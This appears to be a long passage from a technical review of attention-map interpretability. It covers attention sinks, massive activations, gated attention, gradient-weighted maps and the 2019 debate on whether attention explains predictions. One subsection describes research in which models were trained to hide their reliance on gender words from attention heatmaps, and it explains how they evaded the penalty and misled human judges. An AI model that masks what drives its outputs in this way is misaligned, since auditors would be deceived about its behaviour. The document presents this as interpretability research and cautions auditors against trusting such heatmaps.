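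In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that the copied content matters. They used pairs of medical scans of the same patient, with and without a contrast agent that makes some tissue easier to see. Two vision-language models produced similar attention maps for both scans even when they answered correctly only from the contrast scan. For liver scans of this kind, the researchers ran the models on the plain scan but inserted either the attention weights or the value vectors from the contrast scan. Inserting the weights raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in one model and 35 in the other, while the value vectors raised it by 38 and 58.

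The models had answered all these questions wrongly from the plain scan, so any disturbance that changed answers could only raise accuracy. This makes comparing the two swaps more informative than either figure alone. The reverse swap, from the plain scan into the contrast run, also lowered accuracy more with value vectors (25 and 32 points) than with weights (8 and 12 points). Weights evidently mattered, but a heatmap of them would have missed most of the difference between the scans. A map of vector lengths could also miss it if the vectors differed mainly in direction.

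### Weighting by the effect on one answer

Raw weights, rollout and vector lengths don't depend on which possible answer the reader asks about. If an image contains a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same map for both. Chefer and colleagues also objected in their 2020 paper that rollout can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. To address this, they combined gradients with relevance scores. A separate procedure computes these scores by working backwards from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer.

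Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves. For each layer they compute

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

A is now one head's table of raw weights. The gradient ∇A is the rate at which the chosen answer's score changes as each weight increases, and the plus sign means negative products are set to zero. Heads with little influence on the answer have small gradients, so they add little to the average. The method starts with R equal to the identity matrix and updates it at each layer, from first to last, by R ← R + ĀR. The final map is one row of R, as in rollout.

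In layer 2 of the example, the gradients for answer A might be −3, 0.1 and 1.5. Multiplying them by the weights gives −0.3, 0.07 and 0.3, and setting the negative product to zero leaves token 3 with the highest score. For a rival answer B, the gradients might be 4, −0.1 and −1. The same steps give 0.4, 0 and 0, so token 1 scores highest. These gradients partly reflect the value vectors, since changing a token's weight has little effect if the head copies almost nothing from that token.

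The table compares the maps for token 3. The gradient-weighted rows use layer 2 only.

| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Token 2 |
| Rollout, no residual stream | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.12 | Token 1 |
| Rollout, equal split | 0.1975 | 0.3225 | 0.48 | Token 3 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Token 3 |
| Last layer, weight × vector length | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.40 | Token 1 |
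| Gradient-weighted, answer A | 0 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Token 3 |
| Gradient-weighted, answer B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | Token 1 |

Gradient weighting comes closest to measuring what affected a particular answer, but it has limitations. Token 1 counted against answer A as strongly as token 3 counted for it, yet the map shows a zero for token 1. A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict what would happen if a token's weight fell to zero. And it treats each weight as if it could change alone, although softmax forces the others to change too.

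### Gradient maps without attention

Some popular heatmaps look just like attention maps but use no attention weights. The best known is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, an older design for images that usually has no attention at all. A layer in such a network produces many feature maps, each a grid that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes

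map = ReLU(Σ αₖ Fₖ)

where Fₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is the average gradient of the chosen class's score over that map. (This αₖ is unrelated to an attention weight.) Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, which in their networks gave a 14 × 14 grid to enlarge. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights the cat when the chosen class is "tiger cat" and the dog when it is "boxer".

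The name "Grad-CAM" has become less clear with transformers. In their 2020 comparison, Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the classification token's row in the last attention layer, so their version uses attention weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested a map that uses only the gradient with respect to the image's pixels. Its values were sometimes high in plain areas such as blue sky, and they had to filter those areas out.

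### What a published heatmap should state

*Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) describes its heatmaps in enough detail for others to reproduce most of the process. Each heatmap shows the classification token's attention to the other tokens in the fourth layer of an image encoder, averaged over heads. The software rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and enlarges the map by the nearest-neighbour method. The paper places maps from three versions of a model side by side. If the software rescaled each map separately, equal colours may not mean equal weights, so a caption should also give the attention weights at the two ends of the colour scale.

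A complete description would include

- the exact model version, the full input with any hidden instructions, and the software that recorded the weights
- the output token in question and the position whose row the map shows
- the layers and heads, and for selected heads the number of candidates, the selection rule and the data behind it
- the formula, including the residual share for rollout and the chosen answer for a gradient-weighted map
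- any tokens left out, the weight they held, and any baseline used for division
- the colour scale, its limits and any clipping, and for images the grid size and method of enlargement

Even influential papers omit some of this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the 2013 paper that introduced gradient maps for images did not disclose how it scaled them. Publishing the unscaled numbers with the picture would let readers redraw it with a different scale, but to try another head or layer they would need the original recording or a way to repeat it.

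## Outlier tokens that distort both metrics and heatmaps

In most language models, one token, usually the first, receives a large share of the attention and has by far the longest vector in the residual stream. It can therefore dominate both heatmaps and metrics, even though it carries little or no information about the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) measured a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average and 83 percent in one layer.

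### Why heads attend to uninformative tokens

Attention weights always sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. Suppose a head links pronouns to names, and the text contains no names. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, which would mostly be noise. It adds much less if most of its weight goes to a token with a very short value vector. If ordinary value vectors have a length of 10 and this token's has a length of 0.1, giving it 95 percent of the weight limits the head's output to a length of about 0.6. The head then does almost nothing, which researchers call a no-op.

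The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that under a causal mask it attends only to itself, so its vector holds no information about the rest of the text. Many models start every text with the same marker, but a sink doesn't require one. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker. From layer 7 onwards, the first token's vector was still nearly the same for different inputs.

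Softmax alone may not be enough to produce a sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models with only about a million parameters and found that changing just the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

### Sink score and sink rate

The sink score of token j in one head is the average attention weight it receives:

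sink score = (1/T) Σ aᵢⱼ, summed over all T positions i

A layer's sink rate is the share of its heads in which this score reaches a threshold. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) uses a threshold of 0.3. If the first token's score is at least 0.3 in 28 of a layer's 32 heads, the sink rate is 0.875.

Short texts inflate both numbers. In a four-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens gives the first token weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The average is 0.52, so this head would count as having a sink. With 100 tokens, the average would be 0.05. Rizwan and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out the first token's attention to itself. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) counts only attention from the second half of each text.

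### Massive activations

The first token's vector is so long because a few of its entries, called massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are usually fewer than ten, in the same dimensions whatever the input. They appear in an early layer, stay roughly constant through the middle layers and shrink near the output. Periods and newlines often have them too.

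When a few huge entries dominate a vector, its direction after normalisation is almost the same for every text, and so is its key. Heads can then learn queries that match this key. The vector's length alone doesn't attract attention, because most models normalise each vector before the attention block.

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how this works in the smallest GPT-2. Every query in that model includes a learned constant, the query bias. It adds to each attention score a term that depends only on the token receiving attention. This term is very large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns the vector that encodes position 1 into one with three huge entries. The key matrices in later layers respond strongly to these entries and produce a key that closely matches the query bias.

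They tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens. The table shows the average attention weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three huge entries | 0.367 |
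| Disconnect the keys from three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the token's position, not on which token it is. Some of the sink remains without the query bias, so other components must contribute. Many other models with sinks have no query bias, and some have no position vectors or no MLPs. The same circuit can't explain the sinks in those models, so a fix that works in one model may do nothing in another.

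### How one token collapses the effective rank

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved in October 2025 that one very long vector forces the matrix entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first token's direction. The largest singular value σ₁ then satisfies

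σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof is short. For any direction, one can project all the token vectors onto it and add up the squared lengths of the projections, and σ₁² is the largest total that any direction gives. The first token's own direction gives M from the first token and αR from the others, so the best direction must give at least that much. All the squared singular values together add up to M + R, so the strongest direction's share is at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). The entropy H is highest when the other r − 1 directions share the remainder equally, which gives the bound

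H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose 100 tokens have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 10, and a first token of length 1,000 is perpendicular to all of them. M is 1,000,000, R is 10,000 and α is 0, so p is 0.99 and the upper bound on the entropy is 0.10, which the entropy equals here. The singular values have the same proportions as in the earlier example with one dominant direction, so the first token lowers the effective rank from 100 to about 1.1 with squared singular values and to 20 with plain ones. Subtracting each column's average first barely changes either result.

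The other 100 vectors are unchanged, so the fall in effective rank is no evidence that they hold less information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless describe the low entropy in middle layers as compression and suggest that the model uses it to condense its input. In Pythia 410M, their bound almost equalled the measured entropy in those layers, so the first token could account for nearly all the drop. This makes it more likely that massive activations also caused the very low effective ranks that Chakraborty and colleagues reported.

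To test whether massive activations cause both the low entropy and the sinks in LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, which kept that token's vector within twice the length of the others. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to 0. The entropy result is much harder to interpret than the sink result because the paper gives entropy in bits but also calls it normalised. If the figures are in bits, 0.5 is still an effective rank of only 1.4.

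The link is weaker in other models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention cases in which sinks remained after the entropy recovered, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations but not sinks. So sinks can exist without massive activations, even though massive activations can produce them.

### Sinks in later tokens and image patches

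Excluding the first token doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2025) found that some models turn other uninformative tokens into sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22. An MLP then gave them very long vectors in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Secondary sinks like these lasted 2 to 22 layers.

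Secondary sinks may help explain why *The Tell-Tale Norm* found that shrinking the longest vectors hurt Qwen3-14B far more than a model based on Llama. Wong and colleagues found these sinks in Qwen3 but not in Llama 3.1. Some of the longest vectors in Qwen3-14B may therefore have been sinks rather than signs of intensive reasoning.

In vision transformers, the sinks are typically background patches with little information, according to Su and colleagues. On a heatmap, such a patch can appear as a bright spot on an empty wall. Vision-language models inherit a text sink from their language model, and some also have sinks among the image tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing an image sink from models with full attention shifted the attention to the text sink, not to the relevant object, and hardly changed the answers. Removing a sink can therefore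 make a heatmap look better without increasing the model's attention to the object.

Sinks like these led researchers to add register tokens to vision transformers. Registers are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Surplus attention can go to them instead of to a patch.

### Useful function or defect

Removing sinks or massive activations from a trained model can severely degrade its performance. Rizwan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model processing a long stream of text broke down once the first few tokens had left its memory. Keeping four of those tokens in memory restored its performance. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small GPT model to zero, and accuracy fell from 63 to 26 percent, while setting four random activations to zero did no harm. They also cite an experiment in which replacing massive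 activations with their average over many inputs made almost no difference. Models evidently rely on these values as constants, which is consistent with the no-op explanation.

Sinks may also limit how much information is mixed between tokens. Each attention layer mixes information from several tokens, and too much mixing would make their vectors too similar. A head that attends to a sink does little of this mixing. Fahradyan and colleagues credit this explanation to Barbero and colleagues (2025).

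A third proposal is that sinks store information about the whole input. The first token can't do this under a causal mask, but later sinks can store what came before them, and a patch in a vision transformer can collect information from the entire image. Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, which raised average accuracy across four vision-language models by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the same prompts. These gains are close to the reported standard deviations, so they are only modest evidence that a first token can usefully carry this information.

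However, sinks can make models use their context less effectively, increase numerical errors at low precision and obscure heatmaps, according to Ran-Milo and colleagues. Shi and colleagues weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B without removing it, and the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 53.8 to 54.3 percent. They conclude that a moderate reduction works better than complete removal. But a model that has learned to rely on sinks may need them only because its design offers no other way to switch off an attention head.

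### How gated attention removes sinks

Gated attention adds such a switch. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output Y by a learned gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the normalised residual vector at the attending token, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function σ produces values between 0 and 1. A gate value near 0 suppresses that part of the output, so a head can add almost nothing without relying on a sink. The table compares versions of the 15-billion-parameter model, each trained from scratch. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

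| Version | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a large sink, which is further evidence that sinks don't depend on those activations. In the last row, gates that could never close left the sink almost intact, yet they produced nearly half of the best version's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, so the better results don't prove that sinks were hurting performance. In a smaller model, gating made little difference on texts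 of up to 32,000 tokens (79.8 with gating and 79.5 without on the RULER benchmark). After Qiu and colleagues extended both versions to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the other 31.7.

Several current open models use gated attention, often in only some layers. Qwen3.5 uses it in one layer out of four, according to its model card. Raschka, in *gated attention*, also names Qwen3-Next and Trinity Large, which has gates in all 60 attention layers. Rizwan and colleagues count 24 gated layers among the 93 in Kimi K3, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists gated attention in Inkling 2 Mini, released on November 20, 2026. The other layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use linear attention, so they have no softmax weights to draw as a heatmap.

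A gate doesn't guarantee that a model has no sinks. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Gating didn't remove the sink in their own models, although these were far smaller than any model in practical use.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink instead, as does MiMo-V2-Flash, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Each head has an extra learned score that is included in the softmax but has no token or value vector. In the earlier example, the scores of "powers" had exponentials of 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 2.7. If the learned score is 2, its exponential adds 7.4 to the total. The weights of the four tokens fall to 0.35, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.13, and the remaining 0.35 goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the head's output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying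 the ordinary weights by a sigmoid gate, here 0.65.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that the learned sink in gpt-oss-20b takes 34 to 48 percent of the attention, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still saw first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss. MiniMax's developers got a similar result when they tested a learned sink, which is partly why they left it out of their final design (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026).

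### Correcting metrics and heatmaps

The simplest remedy for effective rank and similar metrics is to compute them with and without the outlier tokens. Leaving out the first token in the worked example brings the effective rank back to 100. To find outliers elsewhere, Wong and colleagues look for tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. The corrected metric describes the ordinary tokens better but leaves out a vector that the model may need to work properly, so both figures are worth reporting.

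Another option is to scale every vector to the same length first. The effective rank in the example is then 101, because the first token counts as one more direction. But scaling hides real differences in length, and several sinks pointing the same way would still lower the effective rank.

Removing the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the other weights can make two very different prompts look alike. For example, a head might give the sink 95 percent of its attention on one prompt and 40 percent on another. If the remaining weights have the same proportions, the rescaled heatmaps will be identical, even though the head was nearly inactive on the first prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength in the middle and late layers varies with the prompt, so comparing prompts also requires the omitted weights. With a learned sink, the omitted weights include the share of attention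 that no token received.

Weighting attention by the length of the copied vectors makes most sinks fade without anyone choosing which tokens to exclude, but it also hides that the head was attending to a sink. An image patch that stores information about the whole picture could stay bright because it has a long value vector, even if that information came from other patches.

Gated models need a further correction because the gate acts after the attention weights and value vectors are combined. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* describes a small gated model in which the first token still received 7.1 percent of the attention. The vector that the heads copied from it had an ordinary length, and the gate suppressed the result. Even a value-weighted heatmap would show that token as a real contributor unless it also accounted for the gate.

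## Proofs and experiments on whether different attention weights give the same output

A heatmap corrected for sinks, value vectors and gates shows more accurately what the heads did, but it may still not explain the output. If the model would have given the same answer while attending to entirely different words, the highlighted words can hardly be the reason for that answer. Researchers have studied this possibility with proofs about single heads and with experiments that change a trained model's attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

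### Why the weights are not unique

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and different weights can give the same sum. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third vector is the average of the other two, so moving equal amounts of weight from the first two tokens to the third doesn't change the output. A heatmap would highlight tokens 1 and 2 for the first set of weights and token 3 for the second.

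This can happen whenever the value vectors are affinely dependent, meaning that some changes to the weights add up to zero and leave the weighted sum unchanged. In the example, the changes are −0.3, −0.3 and +0.6. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that such changes always exist if the text is long enough. Suppose a position can see n tokens, and each value vector has d entries. Keeping the output the same puts d conditions on the changes, and keeping the total weight at 1 adds another, so at least n − d − 1 independent directions of change remain. Softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. If n is greater than d + 1, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same head output, and so the same model output.

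BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so its attention weights stop being unique at 66 tokens, if not earlier. In a model with 128 entries per value vector, the attention weights for the last of 8,192 tokens can change in at least 8,063 independent directions without changing the head's output. With a causal mask, early positions attend to few tokens, so their weights may still be unique.

However, the alternatives may be very close to the original weights. If nearly all the weight is on one token, many of the directions reduce weights that are already close to zero, so the steps must be tiny to keep those weights from becoming negative. The proof also chooses weights freely, whereas a head computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the dimension of the key vectors therefore matters too. With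 the keys fixed, a head can change its weights only through its query, and a query with 64 entries can't produce every pattern of weights over 1,000 tokens.

### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. In the example, both sets of weights become one third for each token. For BERT, effective and raw weights were identical in texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, only the raw weights peaked at separator tokens. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heads copy only short vectors from these tokens, since a token with a value vector of zero always has an effective weight of zero.

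Effective weights can be negative, so they can't always be read as shares. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a version whose weights always sum to 1, and they claim to prove that these weights are never negative. The claim is false, because three tokens with values 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 get effective weights of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

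Both methods also discard useful information. The two sets of weights in the first example give the same output only for that example's value vectors. If a different word at position 3 changed the third vector to (1, 0) and the weights stayed the same, the first set would give (0.6, 0.4) and the second (0.9, 0.1). The head depends more on token 3 with the second set, as the raw weights indicate. The effective weights would wrongly predict (0.67, 0.33) for both sets. The proof therefore shows that a head's output doesn't determine its weights, but the weights can still show what the head relied on.

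### From a weight to a contribution

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what attention weights leave out in a simple text classifier. It has one attention layer whose heads feed directly into a linear output, so its score is

f = (1/K) Σ αₜ (w · vₜ), summed over all K heads and all tokens t

where αₜ is the attention weight of token t, vₜ is its value vector and w contains the head's output weights. If f is above zero, the model classifies the text as positive. The product w · vₜ is how strongly the copied content pushes towards that class, and it can be negative or zero. A word with an attention weight of 0.6 and a push of 0.1 adds 0.06 to a head's score, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a push of −2 subtracts 0.2. On a heatmap, the first word would look six times as important.

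In one of their examples, all the methods they compared gave the word "questionable" a high score, but attention couldn't show that the word counted against a positive rating. Attention ranked "popular" first whether they averaged the heads or took the largest weight, and no other method ranked it first.

Lopardo and colleagues also derived formulas for two of those other methods. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding has one term for what the head copies from the token and another for how the token's key affects the attention weights. LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, gives approximately

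1.5 × (αₜ (w · vₜ) − α′ₜ (w · v′ₜ)), averaged over heads

for long texts in which no word repeats. The marked quantities belong to the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. Both formulas contain the attention weight, which helps explain why attention often correlates with these methods, but they also contain w, which a heatmap ignores. The formulas apply only to this model, which has no MLP, no residual stream and no second layer.

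### Shuffled and adversarial weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began the experimental debate. Most of the models it tested were LSTMs, recurrent networks that here read a text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors using one set of weights, and a final layer made the prediction. The tasks were question answering, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and seven kinds of two-way text classification, on texts including film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes.

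Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention and by gradients, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings put about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately before averaging, τ was about 0.65, or 83 percent of pairs.

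The gap suggests that much of the problem arises before the attention layer, where a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ could also be lower because many unimportant words are ranked in an arbitrary order. But the same noise should have affected τ for gradients, which agreed much better than attention did with the effect of leaving out each word.

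They also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, keeping the word vectors the same. Separately, they searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was", yet the model gave the review a 1 percent probability of being positive in both cases. Shuffling changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. For patients with diabetes, however, moving attention away from a few words in their notes did change the prediction, probably because those words were strong evidence.

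The proof makes the success of the adversarial search less surprising. A two-way prediction depends on a single score, so each word in effect contributes one number instead of a long vector. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the score. The shuffling result is more informative because random changes to the weights are not guaranteed to preserve the score. It suggests that the recurrent network had spread the evidence over so many vectors that almost any average of them gave the same answer.

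### Weights a trained model could produce

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) raised two objections. First, a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learns alongside it, so the model would not have produced weights that someone inserts after training for a single text. Second, finding another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

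Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they left those datasets out of the later tests. If a model performs just as well without learned attention, it is unsurprising that changing the weights has little effect on its output. F1 fell by 0.02 on IMDB and by 0.07 on the diabetes notes.

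They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film reviews from the SST dataset, the weights barely varied between models. On notes from patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights no longer looked unusual. This makes the adversarial result less surprising, but it doesn't make the heatmaps more reliable, since two equally accurate models could highlight different words in the same note.

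To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original's. They measured the distance between weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, where the maximum means no overlap. On IMDB, one adversarial model reached an average distance of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. So even under their stricter rule, a model could have very different weights and make almost the same predictions. They also found that this happens considerably less easily than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

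In their last test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table shows this model's F1 score with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
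| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or nearly best on every dataset, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four. They could still describe the adversarial model accurately, because it may have moved evidence into the vectors of neighbouring words and attended to it there. A model that processes each word separately can't use evidence there. The test measures whether attention picks out informative words, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

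### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Unlike hiding words in the input, this leaves everything before the attention layer unchanged, so it tests only whether the vectors with high attention weights are the ones that matter to the rest of the model.

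Erasing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, but often neither had much effect. In models that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90 percent of texts. This is probably partly because several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic.

Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. The gradient has the advantage of also reflecting the copied content,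 as in gradient-weighted heatmaps. But a decision often changed only after most of the weights were gone, so an explanation listing them would be very long.

Without an encoder to mix the words, decisions changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This result and the higher τ for Jain and Wallace's simpler encoder are good evidence that a heatmap is a less reliable guide to input words when a model mixes them before attending. Transformers mix words in every layer, so the problem should affect them too, at least after the first layer.

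### Tasks that depend on attention

In text classification, it may be unusually easy to change attention weights without affecting the output. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models on a wider range of tasks. The first three scores in the table are percentages of correct answers, and the last is BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

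| Task | Learned weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| Answering questions about a short story (bAbI) | 96.1 | 28.3 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 1.6 |

The SNLI score is about what random guessing among three answers would give. Training with equal weights from the start still lowered it by 42 points, but lowered the IMDB score by less than one. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models compute their weights. With a single text, each word's score depends only on its own vector, so attention just scales that vector up or down. In the other tasks, the score also depends on a second text or on the translation so far, and attention has to find the part of the input that matches it.

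They conclude that attention is interpretable when a model depends on it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the weights as a whole strongly affect the output in these tasks. Shuffling the weights can make a model fail even if the largest weight wasn't on the word that mattered most.

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all the tasks, including film-review classification, where the recurrent models had lost little. Part of the drop may be an artifact of shuffling, because changing several layers can put later layers into states that never occurred in training. Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness rules out such states. Still, the finding that shuffling hardly matters in models with a single attention layer evidently doesn't carry over to transformers.

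### Models trained to show misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while appearing to ignore them. They added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − m)

where m is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength. If those words hold half the attention, the penalty is 0.69λ, and at 1 percent it is only 0.01λ. Nothing in the penalty discourages the model from using the words in some other way.

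One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. Another was to identify a person's gender when the label depended entirely on the pronouns. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of attention on gender words, averaged over heads for BERT.

| Model and task | Gender words removed | Normal training | Training with the penalty |
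|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| LSTM, gender | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.001%) |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (below 0.001%) |

The gender task is the clearer demonstration, because neither model came close to its full accuracy without the pronouns. The models must therefore still have used the pronouns, although a heatmap would show almost no attention on them. Looking at the heads one by one wouldn't necessarily help, since a version of the penalty aimed at the single most attentive head worked just as well. The method failed for the LSTM on one task, which combined film reviews with irrelevant sentences. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 77 to 61 percent, while BERT, a larger model, stayed at 91 percent.

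Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways models evaded the penalty. The recurrent network passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero, it still classified more than 99 percent of the biographies correctly. A model without an encoder couldn't pass information between words this way. It instead learned longer vectors for the forbidden words, which offset their small weights. Weighting the heatmap by vector length would expose the second method but not the first.

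The heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the occupation predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop to zero is easy to understand because the gender words were no longer highlighted.

These results show that a heatmap can't prove a model ignored something, particularly if the developer who supplies the heatmap also trained the model and has a reason to hide what it uses. Because the penalty rewarded the models for misleading attention, the results don't show that ordinary training produces it.

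### What carries over to transformers

Much of the 2019 evidence comes from models unlike today's. Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies concern the same design. Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional encoders and models without an encoder, but no transformers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate relied largely on encoder models that classify text rather than models that generate it.

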